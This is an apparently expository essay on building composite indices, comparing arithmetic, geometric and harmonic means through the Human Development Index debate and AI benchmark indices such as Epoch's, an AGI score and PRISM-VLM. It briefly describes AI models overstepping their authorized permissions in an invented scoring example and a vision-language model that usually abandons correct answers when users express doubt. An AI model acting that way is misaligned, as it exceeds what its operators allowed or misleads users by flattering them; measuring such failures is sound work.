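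Missing evidence is another difficulty for averages. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* averages four equally weighted pillars of AI governance, such as transparency and accountability. It calculates the score in three ways, by counting unknown indicators as 0, leaving them out, or counting them as 1. The gap between the lowest and highest scores equals the share of indicators without evidence. OpenAI had the best coverage in the pilot, at about 40%, so its lowest and highest scores were about 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. For procurement, Mushkani recommends using the lowest of the three scores and requiring a minimum score on each pillar.

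### The case for averages

In a weighted average, a one-point gain in any sub-score raises the index by that sub-score's weight, whatever the other scores are. An index equal to the lowest sub-score doesn't rise until that sub-score improves, so it is a poor way to track a model that is getting better at everything else. Averaging also limits the effect of marking errors. A five-point error on a test with a weight of 10% moves the index by half a point, wherever on the scale it occurs.

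Readers of a weighted average can also see what each part contributes. Sebastian Raschka's gallery of model profiles lists Mistral Large 4's scores on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Each part has a weight of one quarter, so they contribute 10.2, 4.7, 3.3 and 7.9 points, which add up to the published total of 26.0 apart from rounding. Knowledge work accounts for more than a third of the total. Readers can use the coding score alone if that is all they care about, or change weights they disagree with.

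These are real advantages, and the economist Sudhir Anand has also defended the average for the Human Development Index. But the advantages come from the constant rate of exchange, so an index builder can't keep all of them while ruling out compensation.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the capability that best explains each model's benchmark scores, instead of averaging the scores. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

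Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the current version. Each benchmark gets an S-shaped curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

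| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply. WeirdML separates them less well there, but remains useful over a wider range.

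Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them all together. Ho and colleagues started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to reduce the squared gaps between the predicted and actual scores. The current version instead uses Bayesian statistics to produce a range of plausible capabilities for each model and to estimate how noisy each benchmark is. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's range, along with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the assumptions are right.

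Benchmark scores alone don't determine the index's scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the values of two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The anchors have no uncertainty, and every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them. The index is an interval scale, like Celsius, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

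Joint estimation lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. Suppose one model averages 90% on easy benchmarks and another averages 40% on hard ones. A plain average puts the first model ahead. If enough other models have taken both sets, their results show how much harder the second set is, and the 40% may be the better performance. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about one in five of the possible combinations. An average over all 38 would have needed invented values for the other four fifths.

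The method only partly solves the problem of missing results. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near 0 or 1 give little information about where the model is on the curve. Results can also be missing selectively, such as when a developer publishes only its best ones. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this risk, and Epoch reduces it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

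A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. New results change the estimated difficulties and slopes of benchmarks, which changes the estimates for every model tested on them. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet. Results from better models would correct those estimates and also shift older models' scores. Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight.

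### Compensation in a single-factor model

A high score on one benchmark can still make up for a low score on another. If we hold the two curves in the table fixed and estimate capability by least squares, as Ho and colleagues did, a model that scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI gets about 150. So does a model that scores 81% and 62%. Near these scores, a model needs about 22 more points on WeirdML to offset a loss of ten points on ARC-AGI.

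That rate of exchange depends on the slopes and on where the model sits on each curve, so it changes as models improve, and nobody chose it directly. A benchmark on which nearly every model scores 99% has almost no influence on their capability estimates. In the current version, a noisier benchmark also gets less weight. Epoch says that the index gives more weight to benchmarks with more signal about general capability, and that highly specialized models can get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

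Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. To test how much this simplification loses, they compared predicted scores with actual ones. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the error was systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on an image-understanding benchmark, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

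They also compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take people. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. One mathematics benchmark reached 97%, but on only about ten models. This is decent evidence that the shared factor is more than an artefact of Epoch's choice of benchmarks.

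One factor is therefore a fair summary when the scores mostly rise and fall together and the reader wants to know the general level. It is more useful for judging how fast AI is improving than for deciding which model to buy for coding. Epoch AI's *Overview* points to separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics, which help with narrower questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that safety scores meet the first condition much less well. If a builder added a test of staying within authorized scope to Epoch's benchmarks, and scores on it were unrelated to capability, the estimation would give the test a nearly flat curve. With a slope of 0.01, a model would need 277 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on the test. In the least-squares calculation above, a point on this test would count about a seventeenth as much as a point on ARC-AGI. Model A's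 score of 0.20 would then hardly affect its index, because the scope test measures something that the other benchmarks don't.

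## The geometric mean and the dispute over the Human Development Index

A builder can use a geometric mean to make model A's 0.20 on staying within authorized scope lower its index more than it would under an arithmetic mean. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched its Human Development Index (HDI) from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010. Several economists objected, mainly because of what the new formula implied for poor countries.

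### The power mean

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to one family, the power mean. With weights that add up to 1, its formula is

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

We raise each sub-score to the power p, take the weighted average, and raise the result to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. With p = −1, we average the reciprocals and take the reciprocal of the result, which is the harmonic mean. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest sub-score.

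Here are the three models from the invented example, with equal weights:

| Rule | p | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.688 |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.656 | 0.650 | 0.678 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.472 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.200 | 0.650 | 0.500 |

B scores 0.65 under every rule because its four sub-scores are equal. The scores of A and C fall as p falls, and A's falls faster because its sub-scores are further apart. A ranks first when p is above about 0.8, C ranks first from there down to about −0.9, and B ranks first below that.

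The geometric mean still allows a lot of compensation. Suppose A improved to a perfect 1.00 on reasoning, coding and refusing misuse, but stayed at 0.20 on scope. Its geometric mean would be 0.669, just ahead of C's 0.668. Its harmonic mean would be 0.50, so A could not match B or C on that measure without improving on scope.

### What one more point adds

To find out how much a small gain in one sub-score adds to the index, we can write the formula as Mᵖ = w₁x₁ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ and differentiate both sides with respect to xᵢ:

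p × M^(p−1) × (change in M) = p × wᵢ × xᵢ^(p−1) × (change in xᵢ)

Rearranging gives

change in M / change in xᵢ = wᵢ × (M / xᵢ)^(1−p)

For the arithmetic mean the exponent is 0, so an extra point on a sub-score adds its weight wᵢ to the index, whatever the scores. For the geometric mean a point adds wᵢ × M / xᵢ, which is more than the weight if the sub-score is below the index and less if it is above. The harmonic mean squares the ratio, so a point adds wᵢ × (M / xᵢ)². The next table gives these rates for model A at its current scores.

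| Rule | Added by a point on scope (now 0.20) | Added by a point on reasoning (now 0.90) | Points of reasoning that offset a point of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.75 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.39 | 0.07 | about 20 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0 | no number is enough |

M appears in the geometric mean's formula, so the gain from an extra point on scope also depends on the other three scores. If A got worse at reasoning, an extra point on scope would add less to its index.

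### How UNDP calculates the index

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) tracks progress with the HDI, which rose globally by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

UNDP first rescales four indicators using fixed bounds. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the example of Benin in 2023. Incomes are in 2021 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

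| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Expected years of schooling, for children | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Mean years of schooling, for adults | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| National income per head | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The technical notes call the minimums "natural zeros". The minimum for life expectancy is 20 years because no country had a lower one in the 20th century. The minimum for schooling is 0 because societies can subsist without formal education. The minimum for income is only $100 because official data miss much of what people in the poorest economies grow or make for themselves.

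UNDP takes the logarithm of income and of its two bounds before rescaling, because UNDP reasons that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do and be (their "capabilities"). Doubling a country's income therefore adds 0.105 to its income index, whether from $2,000 to $4,000 or from $20,000 to $40,000. Income above $75,000 adds nothing, and nine countries were over that limit in 2023.

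Benin's education index is the arithmetic mean of its two schooling figures, 0.396. The HDI is the geometric mean of the scores for health, education and income:

HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

The arithmetic mean of the same three numbers is 0.525. The geometric mean is only 0.010 lower because Benin's three scores are fairly close together.

The choice of mean for schooling makes a bigger difference. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, notes that the 2010 index also used a geometric mean for the two schooling indicators. That would give Benin 0.351 for education and an HDI of 0.495. UNDP now lets the two indicators compensate for each other fully, because many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get all their children into school. This seems reasonable, since today's pupils will be the adults in later surveys, and a government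 can do little about the schooling its older citizens missed. The HDI allows only partial compensation between education, health and income.

### Why UNDP changed the mean

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three dimensions, a method critics had objected to since the index's early days. The economist Meghnad Desai argued in 1991 that people need to be able to realize their capabilities together, so an index should limit how far one dimension can substitute for another.

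UNDP's 2010 report gave similar reasons, which Anand quotes. It said that the dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes, that poor performance in any of them would be "directly reflected" in the index, and that the new method "captures how well rounded a country's performance is". Anand correctly replies that the old index reflected poor performance too. But UNDP probably meant that the new index penalizes imbalance, which the old one didn't.

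Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, gave a better argument in a blog post defending the change. He imagined a country that has just had a health crisis such as an HIV epidemic. It should surely put more emphasis on improving health than before, but under the arithmetic mean an extra year of life expectancy adds the same amount to the index before and after the crisis.

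In Benin's case, the geometric mean does shift the emphasis towards health when life expectancy falls, as Rodríguez wanted. At Benin's actual life expectancy of 60.8 years, one more year adds 0.0042 to the HDI. If an epidemic cut life expectancy to 50 and left schooling and income unchanged, an extra year would add 0.0052. Under an arithmetic mean, an extra year adds 0.0051 in either case.

### The implied price of a year of life

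Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out this price for each country, as the extra income per person that would keep the HDI constant if life expectancy fell by a year. To get it, we divide what a year of life expectancy adds to the index by what a dollar adds. For the geometric mean the result is

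price = income × [ln(maximum income / minimum income) / (maximum − minimum life expectancy)] × (income index / health index)

The formula for the arithmetic mean is the same without the last factor. The part in square brackets is 0.103 with the bounds UNDP used in 2010 ($163 and $108,211 for income, 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy). Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is therefore worth about 10% of income in every country. The geometric mean lowers this value wherever a country's income index is below its health index. Ravallion found that switching to the geometric mean lowered it in all but eight of 169 countries.

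The table compares Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the 2010 index, with Benin in 2023. The two rows use different bounds and dollars from different years.

| | Income per head | Income index | Health index | Price of a year, arithmetic | Price of a year, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2010 report | $176 | 0.01 | 0.43 | $18 | $0.50 |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 0.55 | 0.63 | $388 | $339 |

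By Ravallion's calculation, a year of life expectancy counts as much in Zimbabwe's HDI as $0.51 of annual income per person. A policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore raise Zimbabwe's HDI. The next lowest value was $5.51, in Liberia, and in the richest countries it was around $9,000.

Zimbabwe had the lowest HDI in 2010, at 0.14, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was next at 0.24. Ravallion asked how long Zimbabweans would have to live for their country to match the Congo's HDI, with schooling and income unchanged. The answer, which Anand quotes, is 154 years. It is so high because the HDI is the cube root of the product of its three component indices, so raising it by a factor of 1.7 through health alone means multiplying the health index by about 5. That index is based on how far life expectancy exceeds a minimum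 of 20 years. Zimbabwe's life expectancy was 47, or 27 years above the minimum, and it would have to be about 135 years above it. According to a World Bank blog post, ten more years of life would have raised Zimbabwe's HDI by only 0.017.

Ravallion also objected to the new HDI's valuations of extra schooling, which he put at "many times the economic returns" in the abstract of *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012).

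### UNDP's reply

Ravallion had found that, under the HDI, a year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest. Rodríguez argued that such figures are not prices of life, because the HDI measures capabilities rather than welfare, and that its trade-offs describe only how much income and health each contribute to capabilities. The gap was so large, he argued, because an extra dollar adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country, which makes its contribution in a poor one look huge by comparison.

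That explains only part of the gap. Ravallion calculated that income in the richest country was 460 times income in the poorest. Under the arithmetic mean, which also uses the logarithm of income, the price of a year is a constant share of income, so it would also differ by a factor of 460 between the two countries. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean.

Ravallion made the same point in general terms in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, and added that Rodríguez's position was inconsistent. If the HDI's trade-offs don't matter, Rodríguez had no reason to object to perfect substitutability, since how far one dimension can substitute for another is itself a trade-off. This seems right. Munda and Nardo's argument about weights applies here too, because an aggregation rule sets rates of exchange between dimensions, whatever its builder calls them.

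But another of Rodríguez's arguments is harder to dismiss. Under imperfect substitutability, a country that does very badly in one dimension should care more about that dimension. Zimbabwe's income index was 0.01 and its health index was 0.43, so income was its weakest dimension by far, and an index that favours the weakest dimension will favour income. UNDP's principle therefore implies a low price for a year of life in a country with those scores. The principle also works in the other direction. In Equatorial Guinea the implied price was 16% of income, the highest share anywhere, which is possible under the formula above only if its income index was well above its health index.

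Still, Zimbabwe's income index of 0.01 depended heavily on the choice of minimum. In 2010 UNDP set the income minimum at $163, which was Zimbabwe's own income per head in 2008. Lowering the minimum to $100 and keeping everything else the same raises Zimbabwe's income index from 0.01 to 0.08, its HDI from 0.14 to about 0.27, and the price of a year of life from $0.50 to about $3.70. That price is still low, but it is about seven times higher because of a change to a bound that few readers would have noticed. Ravallion observed that other bounds would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new mean. In Benin, which is far from every minimum except the one for adult schooling, the two means imply fairly similar prices.

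The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi complained that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez answered that Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Ravallion replied that, on the same data, the switch considerably lowered the HDI of countries with low scores, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Both claims can be true, because a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The switch therefore lowered the world average too, and comparing Africa with that average hides some of the fall.

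### Gains that vanish beside a zero

UNDP had written of the three dimensions in 2010 that "we should not let changes in any of them go unnoticed". Anand gives a counterexample in which a country scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on schooling and 0 on income, and its health score then rises to 0.8. The arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at zero.

Few countries score exactly zero, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree near zero. A year of life adds less to the geometric HDI in a country with low income or little schooling. Anand thinks this goes against the purpose of a human development index. Together with Amartya Sen, he had argued for the "universality of life claims", which he takes to mean that an extra year of life should count equally in every country. The old HDI satisfied this, at least when measured in index points. (Its price in dollars still varied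 with income, as the table shows.)

Rodríguez's defence came eight years before Anand's paper, so it doesn't answer this directly. A defender could say, following Desai, that a longer life gives people more real opportunities if they also have some schooling and money. One can accept this claim about what capabilities are and still believe that every life matters equally. But the claim doesn't justify the zero points UNDP uses. In a geometric mean, a society with no formal education would have an HDI of zero even if its people were rich and lived to 85.

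Sabina Alkire and James Foster, who designed the method for UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI, accept part of this criticism. In a passage that Anand quotes, they call the geometric mean's sensitivity to the lowest values a "signal strength" when the data are well defined, because it draws attention to the poorest, but problematic when the data have no natural zero.

To avoid zeros in its Gender Inequality Index, UNDP counted parliaments without any women as 0.1% female, reasoning that women in those countries still have some political influence. Anand asks why it chose 0.1% and not 0.01%. In a geometric mean of three numbers, the lower value would divide the result by 2.15. He also argues that if influence outside parliament counts, UNDP should measure it in every country, not only in those with no women in parliament.

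### Separate contributions

Anand's other main objection is that a geometric mean can't be split into the contributions of its parts. With an arithmetic mean, health would account for 40% of Benin's total, education 25% and income 35%, and one could split the difference between two countries or two years in the same way.

The logarithm of a geometric mean can be split by dimension, because it is the average of the logarithms of its parts. By that method, education accounts for 47% of the distance between Benin's HDI and a perfect 1, income for 30% and health for 23%. Anand is right that splitting up the logarithm is different from splitting up the index, but it is still useful for finding which dimension holds a country back the most in proportional terms.

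If UNDP published the logarithm of the HDI, every country with a positive score would keep its rank, and the contributions would be separable. A year of life would also add the same amount at every level of income and schooling, as Anand wanted, although it would still add more where lives are short. Both of his objections are therefore about the size of changes in the index. They matter when someone compares a rise of 0.001 with earlier rises of 0.005, but people who use the HDI only to rank countries can mostly ignore them.

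Taking logarithms doesn't answer Ravallion's objection, however, because it doesn't change which combinations of income and life expectancy get the same score. The implied price of an extra year of life in Zimbabwe stays at 50 cents. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong has to choose a different rule, different bounds or a different way of measuring income.

### Sensible trade-offs or sensible rankings

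Anand would go back to the arithmetic mean. Ravallion agreed with UNDP that perfect substitutability was a dubious feature of the old index, but he preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty. It applies diminishing returns to each dimension separately and then adds up the results, as in a simple average of the square roots of the sub-scores. An extra year of life expectancy then adds less where life expectancy is already high, but the amount doesn't depend on income or schooling, and a zero in one dimension doesn't make the whole index zero.

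Averaging square roots ranks cases in the same order as the power mean with p = 0.5, which simply squares that average. Chakravarty's approach can therefore be a compromise between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. For model A, it would take 2.1 points of reasoning to offset the loss of one point of scope, compared with 1 under the arithmetic mean and 4.5 under the geometric mean.

Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version also dropped the special treatment of income, the logarithm, without giving an ethical reason for doing so.

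In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Eduardo Zambrano agrees with Ravallion that Chakravarty's indices have clearly more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but he finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings of countries. This is a problem for anyone building an index, because the trade-offs and the rankings come from the same formula and can't be adjusted separately.

The invented example has the same difficulty. Someone might think that 2.1 points of reasoning is a fair exchange for one point of scope in model A, but also that B, which is decent at everything, should rank above A. With p = 0.5 and equal weights, A scores 0.656 and B scores 0.650. Lowering p enough to rank B first would raise the exchange rate for A above the 2.1 they consider fair.

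Zambrano proposes identifying the assumptions that produce the odd trade-offs and rankings, building an index without those assumptions, and asking the public what the trade-offs should be. This resembles Munda and Nardo's trade-off method for setting weights, except that the answers also shape the formula. People's answers may be inconsistent, but the builder has to examine the trade-offs before publishing, which Ravallion suspects UNDP didn't do adequately in 2010.

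### Penalizing imbalance

A geometric mean penalizes imbalance because the rate at which one score trades off against another depends on the scores, and this rate becomes extreme as a score approaches zero. The dispute over the HDI was mostly about countries with a score near zero. Anyone who wants an index to penalize imbalance should therefore calculate these rates for the most lopsided cases and check that each scale has a true zero.

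Even with well-chosen zeros, an equally weighted power mean penalizes imbalance in the same way whichever sub-score is low, which is a drawback if the builder is worried about one failure in particular. The harmonic mean and the minimum put B ahead of C because C is weak at reasoning and coding, although C stays within its permissions in 85% of tasks and B in only 65%. For a company that mainly wants an agent to respect its permissions, both rules rank B and C in the wrong order.

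Unequal weights help with this. In a geometric mean the weights are exponents, so the same proportional change counts three times as much in a sub-score with a weight of 3/7 as in one with a weight of 1/7. With the weights from the earlier trade-off example (1/7 each for reasoning and coding, 2/7 for refusing misuse and 3/7 for scope), C scores 0.74, B 0.65 and A 0.46. A could no longer catch up with B even with perfect scores on the other three tests.

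But a model with 0.40 on scope and perfect scores elsewhere would get 0.68 and rank above B, despite overstepping its permissions in three out of five tasks. A larger weight on scope would lower that model's score, but as long as the other tests have any weight, high scores on them can still make up for some shortfall on scope.

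## Geometric and harmonic means in AI indices

AI models often score zero or close to it on a test, whereas few countries score zero on any part of the Human Development Index. When a model has such a score, a geometric or harmonic mean can give a very different result from an arithmetic mean, and the difference may depend mostly on how the index's builder treats zeros.

### The AGI score under other means

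*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the following scores in the ten domains of its AGI score, as percentages of each domain's maximum.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
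| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 27 | 57 |

Fourati reports an average of 58 for GPT-5, which is consistent with a working-memory score of 50 rather than 40. The recalculations below use 50 to match the published results.

Fourati computes the power mean of the ten scores for every exponent p from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean). The proposed measure is the average of these means over the whole range, calculated as the area under the curve of the means plotted against p, divided by the width of the range. A model with ten equal scores has a flat curve, so its measure equals its arithmetic mean.

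| Rule | p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 27 | 58 |
| Power mean with p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Power mean with p = −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Fourati rejects the minimum because it changes only when the weakest domain improves, and the harmonic mean alone because it can collapse when scores are uneven. Averaging over the range of p is meant as a compromise between rules that are too strict and rules that are too lenient. But for GPT-5, about 97% of the area comes from positive values of p, because its zero in memory storage reduces the mean to nearly zero when p is negative. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get an area of only about 38.

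### Does general intelligence need every domain?

Fourati argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning enough competence in every essential domain that no weakness rules out generality. The argument draws on findings in psychology that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and that limited working memory can hold back reasoning. It also draws on engineering, where the weakest component can limit a whole system.

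The correlations between human abilities are little help in choosing which mean to use. Readings from five thermometers in one room would also rise and fall together, and the arithmetic mean is a good way to combine those.

The bottleneck argument is better, but GPT-5's scores count against a general version of it. The model scored 100 in both mathematics and reading and writing but 0 in memory storage, so the missing memory didn't limit every other ability, though it does matter for work that depends on remembering earlier sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues note that people work around the gap by putting large amounts of text into the model's context, which uses working memory in place of long-term storage. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say this one uses a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. One ability can therefore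 make up for another on a short task but not on a long one, and no single value of p describes both cases.

The definition of AGI doesn't determine which mean to use either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition as requiring parity across the full profile. But no domain score can exceed 100, so every mean in the table reaches 100 only when all ten domains do. The means differ only in how much credit they give models that fall short of AGI.

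Sufficiency also sounds like a minimum standard, but a power mean doesn't set one. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) makes this point about the geometric mean, which responds to proportional changes but not to thresholds. A model that scores 100 in nine domains and 10 in memory storage has a geometric mean of about 79, the same as a model that scores 79 in every domain. If general intelligence requires a memory storage score above 10, the geometric mean doesn't enforce that requirement.

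Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the plain average because a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still earns nine points for its speed. He blames the equal weights, but a larger weight on memory would only increase the number of points lost, and high scores in other domains could still make up for them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a simple sum can hide critical failures, and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the score. That advice seems sound whichever mean one prefers.

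### The comparison with other benchmarks

Fourati also supports the area score with results from other benchmarks. GPT-5 has an area score of 24 and an average of 58. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and both results are closer to the area score than to the average. GPT-4's area score of 7 is close to its score of roughly 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, another reasoning test.

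This is weak evidence because a percentage on ARC-AGI-2 depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. If the puzzles had been easier, the scores would have matched some other mean. The comparison also includes only two models, each matched to a different benchmark.

Fourati's second application, which computes the same area from 17 benchmarks, gives a counterexample. Gemini 3 Pro gets 67 but scores 31.1 on ARC-AGI-2, one of the 17. If closeness to ARC-AGI-2 supported the measure in the first case, the 36-point gap should count against it here.

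The 17 benchmarks also show how scores near zero, but above it, affect the harmonic mean. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8 against 16.8). Two of its scores are very low: 1.0 on a set of contest mathematics problems, where Claude has 1.6, and 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude has 36.2. If GPT-5.1 gained the 0.6 points needed to match Claude on the mathematics problems, its harmonic mean would rise by 3.4 points. Gaining the 32.7 points needed to match Claude on the screen test would add only 2.1, although most people would probably consider that difference more important.

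### Replacing a zero

With a zero in memory storage, GPT-5 should have a geometric mean of 0. It gets 16 because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor value of 0.000001. With the scores written as fractions, the product of GPT-5's other nine scores is 0.009072, and the calculation is

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.157

(Fourati's formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the same floor would give about 10. The published 16 fits a scale from 0 to 1.)

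Other floors give quite different results:

| Floor, on a scale from 0 to 1 | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-4, area | GPT-5, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.2 | 16 | 7 | 24 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 31 | 8 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 39 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 50 | 24 | 49 |

The models' scores are the same in every row. Each time the floor falls by a factor of ten, GPT-5's geometric mean falls by about a fifth, and GPT-4's falls by about 60% because it has four zeros. The floor also affects how much progress the index shows. GPT-5's geometric mean is almost 70 times GPT-4's in the first row and about twice GPT-4's in the last. The area is less sensitive to the floor, but it still doubles for GPT-5.

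Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. That principle is sensible, but it implies a much higher floor. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain a whole number of points out of ten, so the smallest positive score is 0.1, which is 100,000 times Fourati's floor. They also describe memory storage as "near 0%" in their discussion, although their table lists it as 0. A builder who can't tell 0 from 0.02 shouldn't use an index that is so sensitive to the difference.

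The same sensitivity exaggerates early improvement. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% in memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. He takes the large rise in the index as a sign that the measure rewards fixing a bottleneck. The average rises from 58 to 61, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to 55 and the area from 24 to about 55. But most of the rise in the geometric mean comes from the first point out of ten in memory storage, which would lift it to 50, and the next two points would add only five more.

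Dividing a domain more finely can also create zeros. GPT-5's score of 70 for reasoning combines five abilities. It scored 0 on one of them, adapting to unstated rules, which counts for a tenth of the domain. When Fourati replaces the weighted average within each domain with a weighted geometric mean, reasoning falls from 70 to 19 and hearing from 60 to about 1. With a floor of 0.01, reasoning would fall only to 48. Fourati concludes that even the area of 24 is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. A more cautious conclusion is that the result depends on how finely the domains are divided, since almost any model will score zero on some sufficiently narrow ability.

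### PRISM-VLM and the harmonic mean

*PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) uses a harmonic mean to rank 42 compact vision-language models, which answer questions about images and are small or cheap to run. It scores each model in seven ways, using 6,238 items from 15 public benchmarks. The choice of mean can matter, as the results for two of the models show.

| Sub-score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | InternVL3.5-1B |
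|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original question | 0.668 | 0.546 |
| Following formatting instructions | 0.695 | 0.529 |
| Resisting misleading questions | 0.675 | 0.237 |
| Answering several questions at once | 0.374 | 0.188 |
| Keeping a correct answer under pressure | 0.078 | 0.722 |
| Counting | 0.544 | 0.305 |
| Choosing the accurate caption | 0.839 | 0.690 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.553 | 0.460 |
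| Harmonic mean | 0.305 | 0.361 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is better at six of the seven but ranks lower, because it usually changes a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. It ranks 36th of the 42 models by the harmonic mean and would rise at least nine places under a plain average.

Park and Kim give two reasons for using the harmonic mean. The first is that strength in one area shouldn't hide weakness in another, which is a good reason if a deployment needs all seven areas. The second is that the harmonic mean correlates less with plain accuracy (0.79) than the geometric (0.84) or arithmetic (0.87) mean does, so it adds more information beyond accuracy. But adding random numbers to the scores would also lower that correlation, so the second reason is good only if the extra information is useful. Park and Kim acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that the index predicts how well models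 work in deployment.

The robustness checks are more thorough than is usual for AI indices. Ranks from the harmonic mean correlate at 0.97 with those from the arithmetic mean, 0.99 with the geometric mean and 0.95 with the minimum, and Gemini 3 Flash comes first under all four. Individual models still move by up to ten places between the arithmetic and harmonic rankings. Using a second language model as judge hardly changes the order. Dropping any one sub-score leaves a correlation of at least 0.97, except for the pressure test, where it falls to 0.89.

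The pressure test matters so much because the harmonic mean gives low scores the most influence. Each sub-score has a nominal weight of 1/7, or 0.14, but Park and Kim put the average effective weight across models at 0.26 for the pressure test and 0.29 for answering several questions at once. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the pressure test has about 90% of the effective weight.

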